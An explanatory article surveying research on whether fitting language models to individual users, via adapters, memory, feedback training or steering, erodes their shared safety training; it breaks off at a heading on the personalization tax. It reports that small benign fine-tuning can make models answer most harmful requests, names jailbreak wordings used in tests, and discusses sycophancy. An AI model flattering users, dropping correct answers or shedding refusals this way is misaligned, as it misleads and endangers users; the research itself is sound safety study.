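# Does optimizing AI models for individual users weaken their shared safety training?

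## What is shared safety training, and how are models fitted to individual users?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by giving a probability to every possible next word and choosing among the likely ones. Its developer first trains it on a large amount of text and then, in a shorter second stage, trains it to behave as an assistant. Shared safety training is the part of the second stage meant to make the model harmless and honest, so that it refuses to help with serious harm and does not deceive or flatter users. The developer does this once for all users.

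Personalization, which comes after shared safety training, is any change in a model's behavior that depends on who the user is. A system can personalize a model by changing its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), changing the reward it is trained to maximize, or just adding text about the user to its input.

Shared safety training and fitting a model to individual users can work against each other. A preference for quick, agreeable answers without caveats is reasonable, but a model fitted to it may also become more likely to answer requests it should refuse or agree with false claims. A developer can test one shared model for months before releasing it, but can't do that for each of several million slightly different models.

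### From example answers to a trained policy

Safety training usually starts with imitation. People, or other models following written rules, write good answers to a wide range of requests, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. These answers include refusals of harmful requests, such as one for help poisoning a relative, and statements that a question has no known answer.

Writing ideal answers is slow, and comparing two answers is much quicker. So in the next step the model produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any response y to a request x a score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

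P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't account for who is choosing, so the scores end up describing a kind of average rater.

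Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The model (called the policy at this point, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If nothing restrains this process, it tends to end in strange text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model:

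maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model after the imitation step. The average runs over the training requests and the policy's own answers to them. KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over those same answers, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

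How well the penalty protects refusals depends on β and the size of the reward. Under this objective, the best policy gives each response a probability π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model refuses some harmful request 999 times in 1,000, and a faulty reward is one point higher for compliance than for refusal. With β at 0.5, the best policy complies 0.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, it complies about 96% of the time. A large enough reward will outweigh the penalty. The penalty also applies only to the requests that come up in training. If a later round of training uses one person's ordinary chats, with no harmful requests among them, the penalty does nothing directly to preserve the refusals.

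Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to x and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer can then train the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one, with each measured relative to the reference model. The method's low cost makes it attractive when the data and the budget come from a single user.

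This pipeline trains models for both harmlessness and honesty, but testers measure them differently. To test harmlessness, they send harmful requests and measure the share that the model answers harmfully. This is usually called the attack success rate, even when the requests are not elaborate attacks. A careful tester also counts harmless requests that the model refuses, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. To test honesty, testers compare answers with known facts, or check whether the model drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Dropping it is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when the model should correct or disagree with them. A model can become sycophantic while still refusing the same requests, so refusal benchmarks would not detect the change. Raters are probably also less reliable judges of honesty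 than of harmlessness, because they often cannot tell whether a confident answer is true and tend to like answers that agree with them.

### No separate safety layer

Training a model to refuse requests adjusts the same weights that the model uses for grammar, chemistry and tone of voice, so there is no separate "safety layer" that can be left alone while the rest is changed. Any later training that changes those weights can also change the refusals, whether or not anyone intends it.

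Many developers add filters outside the model, which are separate classifiers that screen requests, answers or both. Personalizing the model does not change these filters, so one that blocks instructions for biological weapons works about as well on a personalized model as on the original, as long as the provider runs it. But filters mostly target a short list of severe harms. They would rarely catch flattery or a missing warning about a drug interaction.

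### Five ways of fitting a model to one person

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's aim as finding, for each user u, the policy that maximizes the average of r(x, y, u), a personal reward that measures how well the response y to the request x suits that user. Unlike the objective above, this one depends on the user and has no KL penalty. It has no term for safety either. This is a statement of the goal, and real methods start from a model that already has its safety training and usually change it only a little, but it fairly describes what they optimize.

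Ruth, an invented user, is a retired nurse who wants short answers and dislikes warnings. She has told the chatbot so, and she gives a thumbs-down to long, hedged replies. The provider could act on this in several ways.

| Method | What changes | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward model | The scores: brief answers without warnings now score higher for Ruth | The policy, until someone trains it on those scores or uses them to select answers |
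| Per-user adapter | A small set of extra weights, active only when Ruth is the user | The original weights underneath |
| Training on pooled feedback | The weights, for everybody at once | Everything: Ruth gets the same new model as all other users |
| Memory in context | A few lines of text ahead of Ruth's question | All weights |
| Steering during generation | The probabilities of the next words, or the choice among finished answers | All weights |

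Ruth alone rates too few answers to train a personal reward model, so most methods also use ratings from people who resemble her. An earlier system, HYDRA, gives each user a separate scoring head (a small block of weights that produces the score) on top of a shared model, and its storage grows with each new user. *MoF* (2026) replaces these with a fixed set of shared heads and a shared router that combines them, so a new user adds no trainable weights. A developer could in principle examine the shared heads one by one, but there would still be as many combinations of them as there are users.

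A per-user adapter is usually a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. *Meta-Learning Hyperparameters for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the adapted weights as W' = W + α(AB). W is one of the model's original weight matrices, which training leaves unchanged. Training adjusts only A and B, two thin matrices, and α scales their effect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 8 (eight columns in A and eight rows in B) together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) puts a complete per-user adapter at about 4.2 million parameters. At two bytes each, that is about 8 megabytes per user, or 8 terabytes for a million users. The method *Beyond Retrieval* proposes needs only about 32,000 parameters per user, and all users share the rest.

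Although W is frozen and deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, the model that answers Ruth's questions is W', and nothing in the formula makes W' refuse what W refuses. Summarizing earlier experiments, *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reports that low-rank updates disturb existing behavior less than full retraining does, but also take in less new material. One person's chat history is a very narrow body of text, and the paper also reports that continued training on narrow text, with no general data mixed in, is an established cause of damage to general abilities such as following instructions.

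Training on pooled feedback produces a model that treats Ruth like anyone else, so it is not strictly personalization. It belongs with the other methods because it is also driven by whether users approve of the answers. When Ruth gives a thumbs-down to a hedged reply about dosage, she slightly pushes the model toward hedging less with everyone, including people who have never worked in a hospital.

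Memory does not change the model's weights. *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the risks of personalized models, writes the personalized answer as y = LLM(x, U, M), where the same model receives the request x, a compact description U of the user and a memory M of past interactions. In Ruth's case, the added text might read "retired nurse, prefers brief answers, no disclaimers". Ruth or an auditor can read this text, and deleting it undoes the change. The text might still weaken safety without any retraining, and separate experiments test whether it does.

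Steering adjusts a model's output as it writes. Some methods use a personal reward to adjust the probability of each next word, and others add a user-specific vector to the model's internal activations. In the simplest version, the model writes several complete answers and a small personal scorer picks one. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), the scorer chose among 64 answers and was judged by how closely the chosen text overlapped with what the user had written. Depending on the dataset, a scorer with 30 million parameters achieved between 45% and 94% of the gain from a fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters, in roughly a ten-thousandth of the scoring time.

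This kind of selection can bring out rare behavior even though the policy is exactly the one the developer tested. If the policy gives an unsafe answer to some request 1% of the time, then 64 independent samples have a 47% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer. A scorer trained only on Ruth's taste hasn't been trained to reject that answer, and will tend to pick it if it happens to be the short one without warnings.

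### Erosion and permission

A loss of caution is not always a failure, because the developer may have deliberately let users switch off routine cautions. Suppose Ruth has switched them off and asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The right answer is then the figure without a warning.

Suppose that, after the same adaptation, the model also explains how to give somebody a fatal dose without detection, which is a loss of harmlessness. Or suppose it agrees with Ruth when she misremembers the dose, which is a loss of honesty. The developer meant the model to refuse such requests and correct such mistakes for every user. Losing either behavior is erosion, an unintended loss of a safety behavior that was supposed to hold for everyone.

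A test that only counts warnings or refusals before and after personalization cannot separate these cases, because a falling refusal rate could be good or bad. To tell which, the tester needs a list of what the developer wants to keep fixed, and people disagree about what should be on it. Luo and colleagues, for example, argue that the same guidance on medication can suit one user and endanger another.

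### What is in use, and what is still research

Memory is the form of personalization most people have encountered. ChatGPT got it in April 2024, as a list of saved facts that the model mostly wrote in response to strong cues such as "remember that I'm traveling in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that in April 2025 a background process began drawing on past chats without such cues. OpenAI has since rebuilt the system around that process for what it describes as hundreds of millions of users, including those on the free tier. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* dates the change to June 4, 2026. The process produces text that gives new conversations context, and OpenAI does not describe separate weights for each user. Other products work similarly. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that Anthropic's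 coding tool Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. First Person Labs, the startup in the title, hopes to make models more personal than that.

Users write very little of this material themselves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to a copy of their data. Of these histories, 65 contained memory entries, with a total of 2,050. The researchers searched the user message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget", and found them in only 4% of cases. The system appears to have created the other 96% unprompted, though the search would have missed requests in unusual wording. Dash and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation allows this. They also found psychological information, such as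 a fear of failure, in 52% of the entries.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger audit of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, had almost the same result. It searched in four languages, allowed for misspellings, and classed 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates as automatic. It also found that the system tended to turn passing remarks about symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella) found at least one memory entry for 766 of just over 1,200 people who had donated their data. All of these figures describe the older list of saved memories. Explicit requests matter even less under the newer process, so the share of unprompted material has probably gone up. Ruth, for example, may never have asked for personalization and may only have mentioned once that she used to be a nurse.

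No major chat service is publicly known to train a separate adapter for each consumer. Per-user weights are still a research topic, though the research is moving quickly. Early methods trained one adapter per user, which required a training run for every person. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that step with a method called Profile-to-PEFT. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the general name for training a small number of weights.) The method trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn a description of the user directly into a finished adapter. The paper reports better results than with either prompting or separately trained adapters. A developer using this method would have one hypernetwork to test for safety instead of a separate training run for each user,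 but could no longer mix safety examples into each user's training.

*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to users whose preferences change. Its hypernetwork keeps a compact state for each person, updates it as new conversations arrive, and generates a new adapter once the new material is surprising enough. Across three classification tasks it averaged 74.2% accuracy, against 64.8% for separately trained adapters and 55.7% for the unpersonalized model. Before any personalization, the researchers fine-tune the underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on pooled task data and merge the result into its weights. The "frozen" base therefore differs from the model its developer trained for safety, and this first round of fine-tuning could have already weakened that training. The measures they list are accuracy, rating error, overlap with reference texts, compute use and storage,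 none of which tests whether an adapted model still refuses any requests. The system is also meant to run on users' own devices, where a provider's external filters may not be in place.

Repeated updates also make safety harder to check. In *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026), each user's adapter is trained over a series of periods, starting each time from the previous period's adapter. Training sets aside garbled text and concentrates on the interactions that the current adapter predicts worst compared with the base model. This is a sensible way to follow changing tastes, and it beat the alternatives on histories from 100 users per task, again measured by overlap with real texts. But because the changes build on one another, a developer would learn rather little about the safety of the fifth adapter by checking the first.

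The most ambitious version so far is Mind Lab's *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026), which proposes millions of personal models built on one shared trillion-parameter model, with each user's adapter amounting to less than 1% of the weights. Mind Lab has trained adapters on a model that size, but calls the personal uses "directions rather than solved problems". In its experiments, adapters recalled stored text almost perfectly below about one token (a word or piece of a word) per thousand trainable parameters, but recall collapsed above one per hundred. By that measure, Ruth's 4.2-million-parameter adapter could reliably store about 4,200 tokens, or a few pages of text.

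Mind Lab concludes that facts about a user should stay in searchable memory and that the adapter should carry habits, skills and ways of acting. Its list of suitable contents for the adapter includes "safety routines", along with workflows and tool habits. A provider that followed this advice would move part of the model's safety behavior from the weights all users share to weights that differ from user to user.

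## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken safety training?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It is called benign when the examples contain nothing harmful. Training an adapter for one user and updating a shared model on pooled feedback are both forms of fine-tuning. Most of the evidence on the erosion of safety training comes from experiments that fine-tune on public datasets. That evidence applies to these two kinds of personalization only by analogy, and it is of little use for judging memory, which does not change the model's weights.

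In small models, fine-tuning on harmless data usually weakens refusals. The reported drops range from a point or two to near-total collapse, depending on how the researchers trained the model and how they scored its answers.

### The 2023 result and its successors

Nearly all later work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In that paper, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models that already had safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each for one pass over Alpaca and one over Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, whose instructions concern images. They sent every model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

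For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after fine-tuning on Dolly. For the Llama model, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% on Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% on Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% on LLaVA-Instruct. The fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with the other requests. Higher learning rates (larger training steps) and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) generally weakened safety more, but extra passes over the data did not reliably weaken it further.

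Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, confirmed the effect on newer models with far less data. After they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over 100 random Alpaca examples, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The newer models are not necessarily more fragile, because these runs used a higher learning rate and much smaller batches than the main runs in 2023, and Qi and colleagues had found those settings the most damaging.

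The results are quite different with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the usual form of per-user weights. After 100 examples, the Llama model with an adapter answered only 2.4% of the harmful requests, fewer than before training. After 5,000 examples, it answered 44.8%, while the Qwen model answered only 9.1%. If a user's chats have the same effect as the Alpaca data, an adapter trained on the first hundred exchanges might pass every safety test, but those results would be little evidence of how safe it is several thousand exchanges later.

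Guo and colleagues also found that filtering out the examples that conflict most with safety training helps somewhat but leaves most of the damage. Earlier researchers had often blamed the damage on a minority of unusual examples whose updates push against those of safety training, which suggested that developers could remove them. But fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least such conflict still produced an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A second way of ranking the examples gave 66.7%.

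### Does the training objective make a difference?

Those experiments trained models to imitate example answers. Personalization more often starts from preferences, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies, so it matters whether preference training weakens safety training less. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives, all using LoRA adapters, while keeping the subject matter, model and optimization settings the same. The training material covered school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity.

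They tested safety by putting harmful requests inside five well-known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a refusal. These included telling the model to begin its answer cheerfully, asking it to play an unrestricted character, and asking for a translation into Zulu first. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percent, averaged over the five jailbreaks and all amounts of training.

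| Objective | What training does | Math | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the example answers more likely | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | Imitates the chosen answer and also contrasts it with the rejected one | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
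| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Penalizes departures from the original model | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" ahead of each request | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | Openly asks for bad behavior in about half the training requests, so that the model ties it to being asked | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

The margins of error are between 1 and 2 points, so the objectives are practically tied except in the math column, where ORPO is clearly better than KL regularization.

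The averages don't show the effect of training length. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives hardly differed in safety. From about 200,000 tokens, they diverged, and attack success rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of math, the model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems. The model trained with inoculation prompting was nearly as safe, with an attack success rate of 9.3%, and solved 73.5%.

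Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and DPO consistently leave models the most vulnerable. Their growth curves support this better than their averages do, since supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest average vulnerability on math. They also say that KL regularization slows the growth in vulnerability, but it has the highest average on math. Its penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the math data contained no harmful requests for the penalty to act on.

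KL regularization did better on personality questions designed to detect narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting gave more answers typical of these traits after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of correct arithmetic, while models trained with ORPO or KL regularization showed no significant change. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly stayed level under all six objectives. That is mildly good news for honesty, but the truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions and not sycophancy, which is the more likely failure in a personalized model.

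In preference-based personalization, how much the choice of training objective affects safety probably depends first on the amount of data. At 200 tokens per answer, 50,000 tokens is 250 rated answers, and 400,000 tokens is 2,000 answers. A casual user would stay within the range where the objective hardly affects safety, and a heavy user would eventually exceed it.

The model also became easier to attack after preference training with DPO, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues had included an explicit safety signal by putting unsafe answers among the rejected examples. Ruth's thumbs-down ratings would contain no such signal. ORPO used the same kind of safe and unsafe pairs, so its advantage may disappear when the pairs reflect only one person's taste.

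However, the DPO formula printed in *Objective Matters* leaves out the reference model, which in standard DPO limits how far the policy moves. If the experiments used this formula, standard DPO might do less damage than the paper reports.

### Why harmless examples can undo refusals

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier research. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small fraction of the weights. The model may also revert toward what it learned in its original training, which used vastly more text. Other explanations concern the data, particularly how much the new examples resemble the old safety examples.

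A model's weights are a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and training moves that point. If safety depends on a small part of the model, only a few directions of movement should affect refusals much. Researchers look for these directions with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small step in each direction changes the probability of a given answer, in this case a refusal.

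Guo and colleagues computed this matrix for each block of weights in the model. Among the 64 most sensitive directions per block, the top one accounted for an average of 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the peak sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. Guo and colleagues infer that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, in which detection leads to a refusal.

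The paper's best evidence that fine-tuned models still know what is harmful comes from their answers rather than from geometry. Making two fine-tuned models begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other, with no further training. A few words could hardly have taught the models what is harmful, so the models must have kept much of that knowledge. Another experiment is less convincing. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing, but the model computes its next word directly from that activity, so the copying would have worked after nearly any kind of damage.

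Researchers also dispute whether the sensitive directions belong to safety alone. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, a fine-tuning study, argues that safety does not occupy a separate region of weight space. If the same directions also support ordinary helpfulness, a developer who freezes them also limits what the model can learn about its user.

#### Similarity between new data and safety data

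In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues found that safety training held up worse when its examples resembled the later fine-tuning data. They did their own safety training on Llama-2 base models so that they could control which examples were used. For a given later task, they ranked the safety examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the task data. They trained one model on the most similar examples, one on the least similar and one on a random selection, then fine-tuned all three on the task. Attack success rates were up to 10.33 points higher for the model trained on the most similar examples than for the one trained on the least similar. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to refuse within a narrow range of inputs, and new training in that range overwrites the refusals.

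A preliminary experiment in the same paper is more relevant to personalization. Hsiung and colleagues sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 clusters of similar requests and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a single cluster of requests for lists. The model's harmfulness score rose from zero to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% when the 100 examples were chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. On the Dolly dataset, the corresponding figures were 68.7% and 52.3%. Fine-tuning on similar examples therefore seems to weaken safety more than fine-tuning on varied ones, even when every example is harmless. One person's chat history is also likely to contain many similar requests.

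#### The curvature argument

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even if they depend on only a few directions in the space of a model's weights, because the path of training bends. If refusals depend on d directions out of n, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length along them. For 1,000 directions in a model with 3 billion weights, that is one part in 3 million. This estimate suggests that training on recipes or algebra should almost never affect refusals, but it doesn't account for the bending path.

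Let θ* be the weights after safety training, and g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at that point. Training moves the weights in the direction −g. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + terms of order t³

The first term is the initial direction. The second is the bend, which arises because the gradient changes as the weights move, as described by the matrix ∇g. Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, ∇g g can have one. The theory needs three conditions, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition. In these, F is the Fisher matrix for the safety behavior, P picks out the part of a movement along the sensitive directions, and ε is a small number.

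1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number d of directions each have a sensitivity of at least λ, and the sensitivities of all the others add up to no more than ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** Fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions: ‖P g‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The bend carries the weights into the sensitive directions with a strength of at least γ: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ.

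If all three hold, the movement along the sensitive directions grows with t². The harm to the safety behavior grows with the square of that movement, which gives the quartic law:

loss of safety behavior ≥ constant × λ γ² t⁴

Early in training, the loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The minimum loss is larger when refusals are more sensitive (λ) and when the path bends more strongly toward the sensitive directions (γ). Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, and quadrupling the time multiplies it by 256, so a short trial run could look safe and a run four times as long could fail badly.

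The proof supports the quartic law only for a middle stretch of early training, and only if a remainder term is negligible there. The lower bound on the movement is γt²/2 minus εt and a term of order t³, so it guarantees nothing until t exceeds 2ε/γ. The bound on the damage also has a remainder that grows with the cube of the total movement. Since total movement is roughly proportional to t, this remainder can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

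Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far a finished update extends into those directions. With full retraining, the score mostly separated the datasets that had damaged safety from those that had not, but with LoRA it didn't. They did not measure γ, which takes too much compute, or check whether the loss grows as t⁴.

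Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under their conditions, but their results show that much depends on whether those conditions hold. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after LoRA training on 100 math problems. The Llama model, trained the same way on the same problems, went from 1.11 to 1.10. Its path may bend less, but that is a guess without a measurement of γ. The theory plausibly explains why harmless training can do sudden damage, but developers can't yet use it to predict which users' adapters will become less safe.

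### Which refusals last

The newest explanation concerns the wording of refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, noticed that safety-trained models word their refusals in very few ways. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". The researchers suspected that a model learns these stock phrases as a habit with little connection to what the request means.

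Researchers trained one model to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests and another to give a fixed sentence unrelated to refusing. Both learned their sentence almost perfectly in about 100 training steps, so the first model learned the refusal as it would any arbitrary string. Answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request were already close to what the model might have written, and they produced a training signal about one-eighth as strong (a gradient norm of 7.3, against 58.6 for the fixed refusal).

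The main experiment compared three kinds of refusal in three base models, which had no earlier safety training. The researchers trained each model on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with fixed refusals, an existing chat model's usual replies, or explanations specific to the request. They then fine-tuned every model on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning.

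| Model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual replies | Specific explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Models trained on explanations ended up safest in all three cases. Much of their advantage existed before the harmless fine-tuning began, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as better retention. Qwen lost 30 points when trained on explanations and 26 when trained on fixed refusals. Two of the three models lost the fewest points when trained on the chat model's usual replies. Even in the best result, the model answered about 59% of harmful requests harmfully, so better wording slows the loss but does not come close to preventing it.

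When Zhang and colleagues used DPO for the safety training, better examples helped even less. One Mistral model gave harmful answers 0.06% of the time after safety training and 75.4% of the time after the harmless fine-tuning, or 71.3% with the improved examples. A near-perfect score before personalization is evidently a poor predictor of the score afterward.

If specific explanations do last longer, training on some common preferences would discourage them. Ruth, for example, marks down long, careful answers, such as an explanation of why a request is dangerous. Training on her ratings would favor the short formula, which seems easier to overwrite. Nobody has tested this directly.

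### When a broken model looks unsafe

All these results depend on automated judges that label answers as safe or unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that these labels can be badly wrong when fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to write. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. One of these, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions with a single letter as the answer. After fine-tuning on ARC, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Such a reply gives no harmful help, but the judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled many of them unsafe. The model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and that of the 8-billion-weight version from 6.8% to 35.8%.

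Harmfulness changed much less on the other datasets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected the version of each model that did best on its new task, as a practitioner would. Across four models and the four datasets with checkable answers, harmfulness rose in 11 of 16 cases and fell in the other five. The two largest rises were the ones on ARC just described, and eight of the other nine were under 3 points. Safety often got worse in the first one or two passes over the data and then recovered, for reasons that are still unclear, so a researcher who stops early may report a loss that the finished model doesn't have.

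The result also depends on the test. After training on math problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Zhang and colleagues got similarly conflicting results when they scored the same answers in several ways. Llama Guard classified 44.6% of answers as unsafe for a model trained on fixed refusals, compared with 92.5% for an uncensored model. On the StrongREJECT rubric, which also measures how useful an answer would be to an attacker, the model trained on refusals scored slightly worse, at 0.290 against 0.261.

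A loss of ability can also hide a loss of safety, because a model that can no longer write a coherent answer can't give useful instructions for a crime. In 2023, Qi and colleagues suspected that this was why extra passes over the data did not raise harmfulness further.

This casts some doubt on the most dramatic figures. When Guo and colleagues retrained every weight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That model had lost far more than its refusals, so its 71% attack success rate is hard to interpret. The LoRA result is more trustworthy because that model kept nearly all its knowledge. After 5,000 examples, it still scored 65.3% on MMLU but answered 44.8% of harmful requests. The judging problem would also affect tests of personalized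 models, since an adapter trained for a user who likes one-word answers could produce the same kind of reply that Llama Guard misclassified.

### Which models the experiments cover

The open models in these studies have between 0.6 billion and 13 billion weights, and most have 7 or 8 billion. The only closed commercial model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the 2023 experiments. None is a frontier model (one of the most capable available today), and both Guo and colleagues and Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models of that size. Frontier models also go through longer and more varied safety training than the few thousand examples used by Zhang and colleagues and by Hsiung and colleagues, which could make their refusals harder to weaken.

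Another limitation is that Alpaca and the math problems were written for a general audience, so these experiments can't measure the personalization tax, the loss in safety or reasoning from fitting a model to one person's preferences.

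## What happens when a model is fitted to one person's preferences?

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "personalization tax" and is the most direct test of it so far. The study used reward models and did not train an assistant on their scores, so its results concern personal rewards and apply only indirectly to per-user adapters or memory.

They used three sets of paired answers, each with the choices of several users:

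- P-SOUPS has six synthetic users with deliberately opposed tastes in expertise, level of detail and style. At least one user dissents on every pair, and on 98% of pairs at least 30% of users go against the majority.
- Personal-LLM has eight existing reward models standing in for people. They disagree to some extent on 87% of pairs, but at least 30% go against the majority on only 16%.
- Reddit TL;DR has real people, the five annotators who compared the most summaries of Reddit posts. The corresponding figures are 49% and 27%.

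The table shows the percentage of user choices that each of eight methods predicted correctly with the largest training set. The first method is an existing reward model without adaptation.

| Method | Use of information about the user | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | None | 51 | 62 | 65 |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model three similar past choices | 48 | 51 | 49 |
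| Pooled model | None; one model learns the majority's choices | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| User-ID model | One model sees the user's ID with each request | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| Variational preference learning | Compresses a user's choices into a hidden variable | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| Group preference optimization | Learns from many users how to generalize from a few choices | 51 | 81 | 59 |
| Single-user models | A separate model for each user | 80 | 86 | 62 |
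| Personalized reward model | Learns a vector for each user along with shared preferences | 86 | 88 | 68 |

Personalization helps a lot when users' tastes conflict. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of that user's choices, while a model trained for that user alone predicted 71%.

### The personalization tax

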